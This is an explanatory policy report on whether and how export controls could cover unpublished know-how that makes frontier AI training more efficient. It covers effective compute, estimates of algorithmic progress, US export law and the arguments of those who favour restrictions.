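# Export Controls on the Know-How That Makes Frontier AI Training More Efficient

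## What efficiency know-how is and how export controls work

Efficiency know-how is the unpublished techniques, code, settings and experience that let a developer reach a given level of AI capability with less computation. Companies gain it by running experiments and mostly keep it secret. Some governments, researchers and campaigners want to restrict its transfer abroad, much as the United States already restricts sales of the chips that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Such a restriction would be an export control, a rule that forbids sending a given thing to given places or people without a government's permission. Governments designed these rules mainly for goods that pass through ports. Much of the doubt about controlling know-how arises because it can cross a border in an email or in an engineer's memory.

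### Compute, data and algorithms

Developers make a modern AI model from three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. They train it by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. Compute is the work chips do, which for training is measured as a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, which cover the model's design, the procedure for adjusting its weights, and the choices about what data to show it and in what order.

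Efficiency know-how belongs to the third input. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, uses a wider term, "algorithmic insights", for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems in any respect. The term therefore includes methods that make a finished model cheaper to serve to customers without reducing the computation used in training. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

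Data filtering is one efficiency method that can substitute for chips. A language model learns by guessing the next fragment of a text (a token), checking the guess and adjusting its weights. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six operations per weight for every token, whether the token comes from a chemistry textbook or a cookie notice. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

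Suppose that the developer's chips can deliver no more than that, and that it has collected 30 trillion tokens of web pages and must choose a third of them to train on. A random third will contain many duplicates, navigation menus and spam. So the developer first has people, or an existing model, grade a sample of pages for how much there is to learn from them. It trains a small program to imitate the grades, runs that program over the whole collection and keeps the best-scoring third. If the small program has 100 million weights and spends two operations per weight on each token, the scoring takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the main training run. The chips then do almost the same amount of work on better text, and if the grades were sensible, the resulting model is better. Alternatively, the developer can stop training early, once the model is as good as the random third would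 have made it, and use less computation.

Anyone can read about filtering in published papers, but a company keeps back the details that work at its own scale: which questions the graders answered, where to set the cut-off, how much computer code to mix with the prose, and how often to repeat the best pages before the model stops gaining from them. It found those details by training and comparing many small models, and most of the attempts failed. A rival could repeat the search using its own chips and time, but it could skip most of that work if it had the answers, which might fill a few pages.

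### What a recipient can do with chips, weights and know-how

Suppose an AI laboratory in another country gets hold of a shipment of chips, the weights of a finished frontier model, or those few pages on filtering.

Chips give a laboratory the capacity to run any training method or model, but not the knowledge of how to build a strong one. They are physical objects, so each can be in only one data centre at a time, and officials can count them. American companies dominate the supply. *Beyond Chips*, a mid-2026 policy paper from American Action Forum, reports that US firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent. It describes compute as one of the few inputs to AI that is both scarce and controllable through the supply chain, since China has plenty of data and skilled people. This largely explains why controls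 began with hardware.

With the weight file, the laboratory has a working model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it can run the model, fine-tune it (train it a little further for a new purpose) and draw value from it without any research investment. The laboratory still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the original training took. But the file contains only one model, fixed at the ability it had when training ended, and does not give the laboratory the means to build a successor. Someone who studies the weights can, however, recover some of the techniques behind them.

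The pages on filtering are of no immediate use to the laboratory, but they help with its next model and quite possibly the one after. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a generative advantage and argue that it makes some techniques more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone who stole the core of that method before its inventors published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model they built afterwards much more usable.

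Stolen efficiency know-how is useful only to a thief who can already train language models. Efficiency multiplies compute, so researchers speak of effective compute, meaning training compute times the efficiency of the methods. If a technique doubles what each chip achieves, a laboratory with 50,000 chips gains the equivalent of 50,000 more, while a laboratory with 50 gains the equivalent of 50. The thief also needs data, and engineers who can adapt the methods to different hardware and notice when something goes wrong.

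DeepSeek, a Chinese developer often cited for its efficiency, reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Although a thief with few chips could sell a stolen technique to someone better equipped, a control on know-how matters mainly against rivals that already own many chips and want more. Against a country with hardly any, it would add little to a control on the chips themselves.

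Know-how also spreads differently. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and each form can leak separately. The sender still has the know-how after sharing it. Even important know-how can be brief. Participants in a May 2025 RAND workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

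### The parts of an export control

The United States controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations. Under BIS's *Part 732*, the official guide to the steps for applying them, an exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

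The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Exporters classify their own items and are responsible for any mistakes, though they can ask BIS for a classification, which BIS must provide. An item that is subject to the regulations but matches no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99.

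The next step is to check the destination. Most entries give reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a table called the Country Chart shows which reasons apply to each country. An X in the relevant cell means that the export needs a licence unless a published exception applies. Other rules depend on the recipient or the purpose, and these also cover EAR99 items, which no entry lists. An exporter needs authorisation to supply even an unlisted item to a person under a denial order or for a prohibited end use. An efficiency technique that no entry describes could therefore still fall under these rules.

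A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. It can carry conditions, and breaking one is itself a violation.

BIS's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose an administrative fine without a criminal case. From January 2025 the maximum, which is adjusted yearly for inflation, was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a violator's export privileges, which bars the violator from every transaction under the regulations and makes it unlawful for other businesses to take part in an export transaction with them. A fine based on transaction value suits a shipment of servers, which has an invoice, better than a technique that one engineer explains to another without payment.

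All of this assumes that some item moves. BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing power exported nothing, because it sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. A November 2026 rule departs from that position for some data centres. According to a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether the statute authorises BIS to make every part of the change.

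### "Technology" as a legal term

Know-how can fall under export controls because export law has long treated information as something a person can export. The legal term for this information is "technology", which has a narrower meaning than in everyday use and excludes chips, which are commodities. BIS defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, tables, models, manuals and spoken words.

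A transfer can also happen without a shipment. Under BIS rules, a person releases technology when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item or through an oral or written exchange, inside the United States or abroad. An engineer may need a licence to explain a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign visitor over lunch in California.

Because the definition covers information about the development, production or use "of an item", technology controls depend on something else that the list describes. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined what this means for AI in a 2026 paper on the standards of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty states that coordinates their control lists. Under those standards, a control covers information only if it is "required" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels,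 characteristics or functions of a listed item. The plans for a listed radar's antenna easily meet that test. Brockmann argues that basic machine-learning algorithms usually do not, even when the model that uses them is itself controlled, because they have so many other uses.

Brockmann is referring to algorithms that researchers share openly, and information in the public domain is generally exempt anyway. A secret filtering recipe would not have that exemption, but it would still have to meet the "required" test to be controlled. That seems unlikely, since a good recipe improves a model for customer service about as much as a model for military planning. Information specific to a military use, such as a dataset that an arms maker has labelled for one weapon, fits the test best. Catch-all controls fill part of the gap because they can cover unlisted technology bound for nuclear, chemical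 or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. But they depend on the end use, which is rarely evident from a general-purpose training method.

### What the United States controls in December 2026

Current US controls cover advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, chipmaking equipment, and software and technology associated with the chips. Since November 19, 2026, they also require a licence for such hardware when the exporter knows it is going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the same rule removed entry 4E091, the 2025 control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.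 While in force, that entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or ancillary code, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Commerce Department has also controlled access to finished models by letter. In June 2026 it told the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to two of its models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). None of the five main changes that Holland & Knight lists for the November rule is a control on training methods, and the four bills that American Action Forum described as pending in mid-2026 deal with chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access. These sources do not establish whether some other US rule names efficiency know-how as such. Finding out would require checking the whole Commerce Control List as amended in November, and even that would miss any requirement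 that BIS had sent to a single company by letter.

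## How much computing power a training technique is worth

The case for controlling efficiency know-how depends on how much computation it saves. A technique that cuts the computation for a training run by 5 percent would hardly justify a licensing system, while one that cuts it by two thirds helps its recipient as much as tripling its chips. Researchers have a unit for comparing know-how with chips and can apply it to a decade of models. But their estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and almost all of the evidence comes from published techniques.

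### Effective compute

As a formula, effective compute is

E = C × A

where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to a fixed baseline. Methods that reach the baseline result with a third of the computation have A = 3.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, which the largest runs have now probably passed according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a rival has only enough computing power for 10²⁵. With equal methods, the rival is behind by a factor of 10. If it obtains know-how worth a factor of 3 that the leader lacks, its effective compute rises to 3 × 10²⁵ and the gap shrinks to a factor of about 3.3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits the subject because each further step in performance takes a multiple of the compute, the rival has closed a little under half of the gap. To close the rest, it needs about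 3.3 times as many chips or more techniques worth another factor of 3.3.

An export control would more often apply to a technique that the leader invented and already uses. The leader then has 3 × 10²⁶ of effective compute and the rival has 10²⁵, a ratio of 30. If the technique leaks, the leader loses its advantage in methods and the ratio falls to 10, which reflects only its advantage in chips.

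How much the remaining shortfall matters depends on what one measures. One measure is a language model's prediction error, which training can reduce only to a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the reducible part of the error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. Those models were tiny, but if the same relation held for large ones, the rival in the first example would go from having 24 percent more reducible error than the leader to having 12 percent more.

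*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending keeps growing, while both benefit from the same progress in methods and hardware. The paper proves that the gap between them eventually vanishes on any score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On some scores without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the bigger spender stays ahead permanently. Know-how could therefore be enough for a rival that wants a model good enough for a fixed purpose, but not for one that wants the best model in the world.

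### Measuring the gain from one technique

A technique's value is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. Researchers usually judge improvement by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it was not trained on.

Researchers measure a technique's gain by training one version of a model without it and another with it, recording each version's loss as the computation adds up. They pick a loss that both versions reach, then divide the compute the plain version needed to reach it by the compute the improved version needed. If the plain version needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and the improved version needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. Each version needs its own well-chosen settings, above all the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights). Otherwise the experiment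 may mostly measure which version the researchers tuned better.

Gundlach and colleagues ran this test on a transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapping one published component at a time. Rescaling the signals before each layer's main operation instead of after gave a gain of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser, a rule for adjusting the weights, gave a gain of 1.67 over an older rule. A newer way of encoding the positions of words gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17. Common schedules for changing the learning rate during training differed by less than 5 percent.

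Multiplying such figures overstates the value of a whole package. When the team reverted four components together, multiplying the separate results gave a predicted gain of 3.55 for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the surrounding parts do not suit it. A stolen technique may therefore be worth more or less to the thief than to its owner, depending on the methods the thief already uses.

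### The historical estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses finished models to estimate how fast the whole field has improved, which tests of single components cannot show. The researchers collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 evaluations themselves. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use.

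Their method starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In the version they preferred, loss is a/N^α + b/D^β, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to estimate. They then let N and D count for more each year, at rates fitted to the data, so that a 2020 model behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, adding the two rates gives the growth in effective compute from better methods.

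Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or about a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to an improvement of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They tried around 90 versions of their equation, and pooling the ten best gave a similar central figure but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

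Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain, while the physical compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against relying on the 22,000-fold figure, because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to scaling up compute, and the rest to better methods. These methods include better data, because the equation does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

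The study also has a weakness, which its joint lead author Anson Ho has since pointed out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The study's equation treats every laboratory as equally good at any given date. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and those laboratories may also have more compute, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the study's confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

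### Why newer estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that estimates in the literature range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low estimate comes from the 2024 study, and the high one from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which covers models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher took an index of ten benchmarks and, for each of several score levels, listed the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through those models gave a yearly rate for each level. The rates ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

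A commenter objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had, in the commenter's view, used extra computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Scher recalculated without the two models and got an average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. However, leaving out the one score level with the 30,000-fold rate, while keeping Scher's other weights, cuts the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer summary.

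Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged many benchmarks into one capability scale, estimated how capability rises with compute within a few families of models, and treated any capability above that trend as the result of better methods. Their main estimate lies between the other two, but as Scher points out, the trend's slope is based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

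| Estimate | What it tracks | Central rate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Capability scale, mostly pre-training compute | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Cheaper models that match earlier ones | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
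| Scher, overall view | Cheaper models that match earlier ones | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The newer studies use benchmark scores of finished models, so they also include some gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. One such gain came from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI lists an estimate that this change alone was worth about a factor of 10 on some science and mathematics tests. Reasoning models also use more computation for every answer, and Scher's method counts their higher scores without accounting for that extra computation.

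Scher is also explicit about measuring catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed for a result falls once somebody has achieved it. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that the result is possible and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A distiller needs the stronger model's answers, not its recipe, so a control on know-how would leave that route open, and the high catch-up rates are poor evidence for the value of secret techniques.

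Much of the remaining spread in the estimates comes from sparse data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Researchers discard results that extreme, but smaller distortions from release timing stay in the averages. Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, though Ho admits it might be different on another day. This uncertainty carries over to any conversion of a technique's value into months of delay.

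It is also unclear how much of the progress is algorithmic. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of two changes between 2019 and 2025. The model recipe went from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and the data went from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to a far larger corpus filtered by a trained classifier. The data made more difference, although they call it naive to conclude that work on the models was much less important. If they are right about data, filtering recipes like the one in the previous section may be a large part of what developers have to protect.

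### Why a technique can be worth more to a large developer

Gundlach and colleagues' main finding is that the techniques that mattered most are worth more to some users than to others, whereas this section has so far given each technique a single value. Their tests of small models accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, out of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes the team had not tested, such as better datasets, brought the total to about 76-fold.

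To look for the rest, they trained transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, from 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights. The LSTM's reducible loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.067, more slowly than the transformer's, which had an exponent of −0.093. A transformer without four later refinements had almost the same exponent as the modern one, −0.089.

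Because the exponents differ, the compute-equivalent gain is a function of compute, f(C). A transformer needs compute C/f(C) to reach the same loss as an LSTM trained with compute C. For equal loss, the transformer's compute grows only as C to the power 0.067/0.093, or about 0.72. The gain f(C) therefore grows as C to the power 0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one.

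The second large contribution was a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised them in an influential 2020 paper to put most of any increase into the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in the "Chinchilla" paper that the two should grow equally. That advice fits in one sentence, but its value depends almost entirely on how much compute the recipient has. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain over the older rule, which gives a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 for 10²² and 18 for 10²⁴.

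At 2023 compute budgets, taken as 1.3 × 10²² operations, the estimated total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the new balance between model size and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the gain when measured in logarithms, which let the factors be added rather than multiplied.

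The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The estimate extrapolates from LSTM runs of under 10¹⁷ operations across about five orders of magnitude. When the team changed the difference between the exponents by 25 percent either way, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in these tests, but the study includes no experiments of its own on datasets or on mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token.

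The study may even understate the role of scale for mixture-of-experts, because it uses a fixed gain of 2-fold from earlier literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two other studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. Other techniques may help less as compute grows. *Notes* also cites a paper finding that filtering data helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds at the frontier, a filtering recipe would be worth more to a laboratory with limited compute than to the company that developed it.

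If a technique's value grows with scale, a leak helps the rival less than the technique helps the leader. Suppose the technique is worth a factor of 3 to a rival with 10²⁵ operations and a factor of 6 to a leader with 10²⁶. When only the leader has it, the leader is ahead by a factor of 60. After a leak, the leader is still ahead by a factor of 20, twice the tenfold gap in chips. Restricting chips then also limits what a rival can do with stolen know-how. It may even keep the rival from recognising the technique's value, since a method that helps only in very large runs can look unremarkable in the small tests that a laboratory with less compute can run. A legal test based on a minimum gain would have to specify the amount of compute at which the gain is measured.

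The finding also changes what the yearly rates mean. If nobody invents anything and mixture-of-experts models simply get larger, their efficiency still grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, because larger runs get more out of the same design, but it does not grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers, with the fixed factor of 2. Much of the measured progress came from using more compute on two ideas that their inventors had published, so a 3-fold yearly rate is not evidence that laboratories discover a new 3-fold secret every year. A control on unpublished know-how would not have covered either idea after publication.

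### Unpublished techniques, post-training and inference

None of these studies measures how much computing power an individual unpublished technique saves, though such techniques are what a control would restrict. Ho and colleagues drew mainly on published papers, and Gundlach and colleagues tested published components, none newer than 2023. Scher left out some closed models, including OpenAI's o1, because there was no good estimate of their training compute. With such an estimate, outsiders could work out roughly how efficient a company's methods are as a whole, but not how much any one technique contributes.

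Published techniques could understate or overstate what secret ones are worth. Companies have strong reason to keep their best methods secret, and if they do, the secret methods are worth more than the public ones suggest. But the secrets may also be mostly refinements, and the four refinements that Gundlach's team reverted together were worth only a factor of 1.33. A company could measure what a given technique is worth by training models with and without it at several sizes, but the large runs would be expensive and the company would have little reason to publish the result.

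Post-training is even harder to assess because developers disclose little about the compute they spend on it. Estimates collected by Epoch AI, most of them rough calculations, put the value of individual post-training innovations at a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute. Anthropic has informally estimated the gains at 3-fold a year without showing its reasoning. These gains may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so a model too weak to get any right has nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the value of such methods rises strongly with compute, but finds no study that measures this.

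Inference, or running a finished model, needs a separate measure. A technique that halves the computing power needed for each answer adds nothing to effective training compute in the formula E = C × A, but it lets the same chips serve twice as many users or run twice as many automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses 3.22-fold a year as its main estimate of this kind of progress, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The estimate is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

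The figure is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but one measures the computation needed to train a model and the other measures the price of using one. A technique can improve either without the other, so the similarity doesn't mean that the two figures confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists such figures together, along with a guess of about 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

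Some valuable know-how lets a developer get more useful operations out of the same hardware in the same time, which a count of operations does not show. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which performs a central step of the transformer faster without reducing the arithmetic, and methods for splitting a training run across many chips. Other techniques make training more stable, so that fewer runs fail. In the formula, these gains appear in C, so a study that estimates only A misses them.

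## Who wants controls on know-how, and their reasons

Few people have publicly asked for export controls specifically on efficiency know-how, and even fewer have asked for limits on selling or licensing it. Most of those who worry about leaks want AI companies to guard their secrets better. One US senator has proposed banning transfers to China of almost anything connected with AI, including know-how. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, want governments to stop much of the research that produces the know-how. People make these requests because they fear that China will catch up with the United States, or that somebody, in any country, will build an AI that humans cannot control.

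### Better security inside companies

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for protecting "algorithmic secrets", which include methods that save compute and breakthroughs that make new abilities possible. By his account, thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, although probably only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. He wants companies to start with the habits of secretive trading firms and then, with government help, move to security clearances, constant monitoring of staff, offices built for classified work and data centres cut off from outside networks. He does not ask for export licences, but he does list "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", which would restrict some of the same job moves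 as an export control.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) asks how developers could secure algorithmic secrets and how government could promote this. This is one of about 400 research questions in the paper, not a proposal for a rule. Barnett and Scher favour building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and then halting development at some point.

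Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, made seven recommendations in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 22, 2026). Several would help protect know-how. She recommended that government and companies share more information about threats, that officials press companies to improve their cybersecurity, that the Justice Department confirm that companies may cooperate on defence without breaking antitrust law, and that Congress consider removing legal obstacles to vetting and monitoring staff. The other recommendations concern distillation, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. None of the seven would require a licence to share a technique.

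AI companies own most of the know-how. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes three requests of government: close the loopholes in controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, restrict access to American models and deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI. The second request is headed "Defend our innovations", but it deals with what outsiders can extract from a finished model. Anthropic does not ask for controls on training methods.

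### Limits on publication, transfer and research

Aschenbrenner thought the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances, so he saw no need to ask for limits on publication. He compared this with 1939 and 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to continue their work on nuclear fission but not publish the results. The nearest thing to a formal limit comes from MIRI's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists review before publication as one of 28 ways to check compliance with an international research ban.

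Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* comes closest to limiting the sale and licensing of know-how. Introduced on January 29, 2025, it would ban the export of AI "technology or intellectual property" to China, starting 180 days after enactment. The definition includes trade secrets, so it would cover a secret training recipe. The ban does not mention sales or licensing, but selling or licensing a recipe to a laboratory in China would count as exporting it. A separate part would forbid Americans to pass information about AI research to China, to Chinese companies and universities, or to Chinese nationals working for them. Fines could reach $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals. Neither part exempts published research.

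Efficiency know-how is a tiny part of what the Hawley bill would cover. The bill applies to anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and it defines AI so broadly, as any process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, that a spreadsheet could qualify. In the press release *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), the senator said that the United States had to cut China off from American ingenuity. The bill was still before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025), and the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since its referral there. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A separate proposal would stop sales of training data, which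 is related to the know-how but not part of it.

The most far-reaching proposal is a November 2025 draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in monitored facilities.

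The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build stronger models within those limits. It would ban some research and allow some to continue under monitoring. The restrictions cover work that advances general AI capabilities and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher gives the example of methods for training a model across scattered computers. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

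Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft defines methods to include model designs, optimisers, data curation, training algorithms and ways of splitting work among chips, so it covers most efficiency know-how. A company that found a better way to filter web pages could not use it in a run above 10²² operations until an international body approved it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

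In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder request in a letter to the US government. They asked it to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A 2026 report by the think tank IFP that assesses the letter describes this as building an option, which falls well short of a ban.

### The rivalry argument

Supporters who cite rivalry with China argue that chip controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power, but that know-how can make up for the shortage and American know-how is reaching China. They conclude that chip controls will achieve less than they should unless the United States protects know-how too. Aschenbrenner complains that the United States accepts costs of hundreds of billions of dollars to make compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, while leaking secrets that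 offset the increase.

Good evidence indicates that Chinese developers are short of computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese developers also smuggle chips and rent capacity abroad, so the shortage is smaller than those figures suggest. But leading Chinese laboratories still say a lack of computing power is one of their main constraints, which suggests that smuggling has not solved the problem.

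It is less clear how far know-how makes up for the shortage. Aschenbrenner thinks American secrets could easily become worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He starts from an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. At that rate, a 10-fold gain takes two years and a 100-fold gain takes four, or somewhat less with the post-training gains he adds. His estimate therefore depends on American companies keeping years of discoveries secret and Chinese laboratories finding no equivalents in the meantime.

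Anthropic favours chip controls just as strongly but calls algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Calling them a multiplier does not rebut Aschenbrenner's argument, since a large enough multiplier makes up for a shortage of chips. By "a function", Anthropic means that laboratories discover techniques by running experiments, which take compute. This need for compute looks like a reason to concentrate on chips, but it also makes leaks more valuable, because a laboratory that lacks the compute for the experiments gains more from someone else's results.

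The experiments vary widely in how much compute they take. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Any serious Chinese laboratory has that many chips and could have found those techniques itself. Confirming that an idea still works in a large model takes far more compute, and many promising ideas fail at that stage. A rival with few chips may therefore most want to know which ideas still work in large models.

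It is also uncertain how much American know-how reaches China. Toner reports that in 2023 an attacker entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. But Toner also calls Chinese AI scientists innovative and warns against making policy as if they relied only on theft. Anthropic says they are close to the frontier because of talent, evasion of chip controls and distillation, and does not mention stolen training methods. Aschenbrenner could reply that good spies leave no trace. That is a reason for better security, but it doesn't help estimate how much has been stolen.

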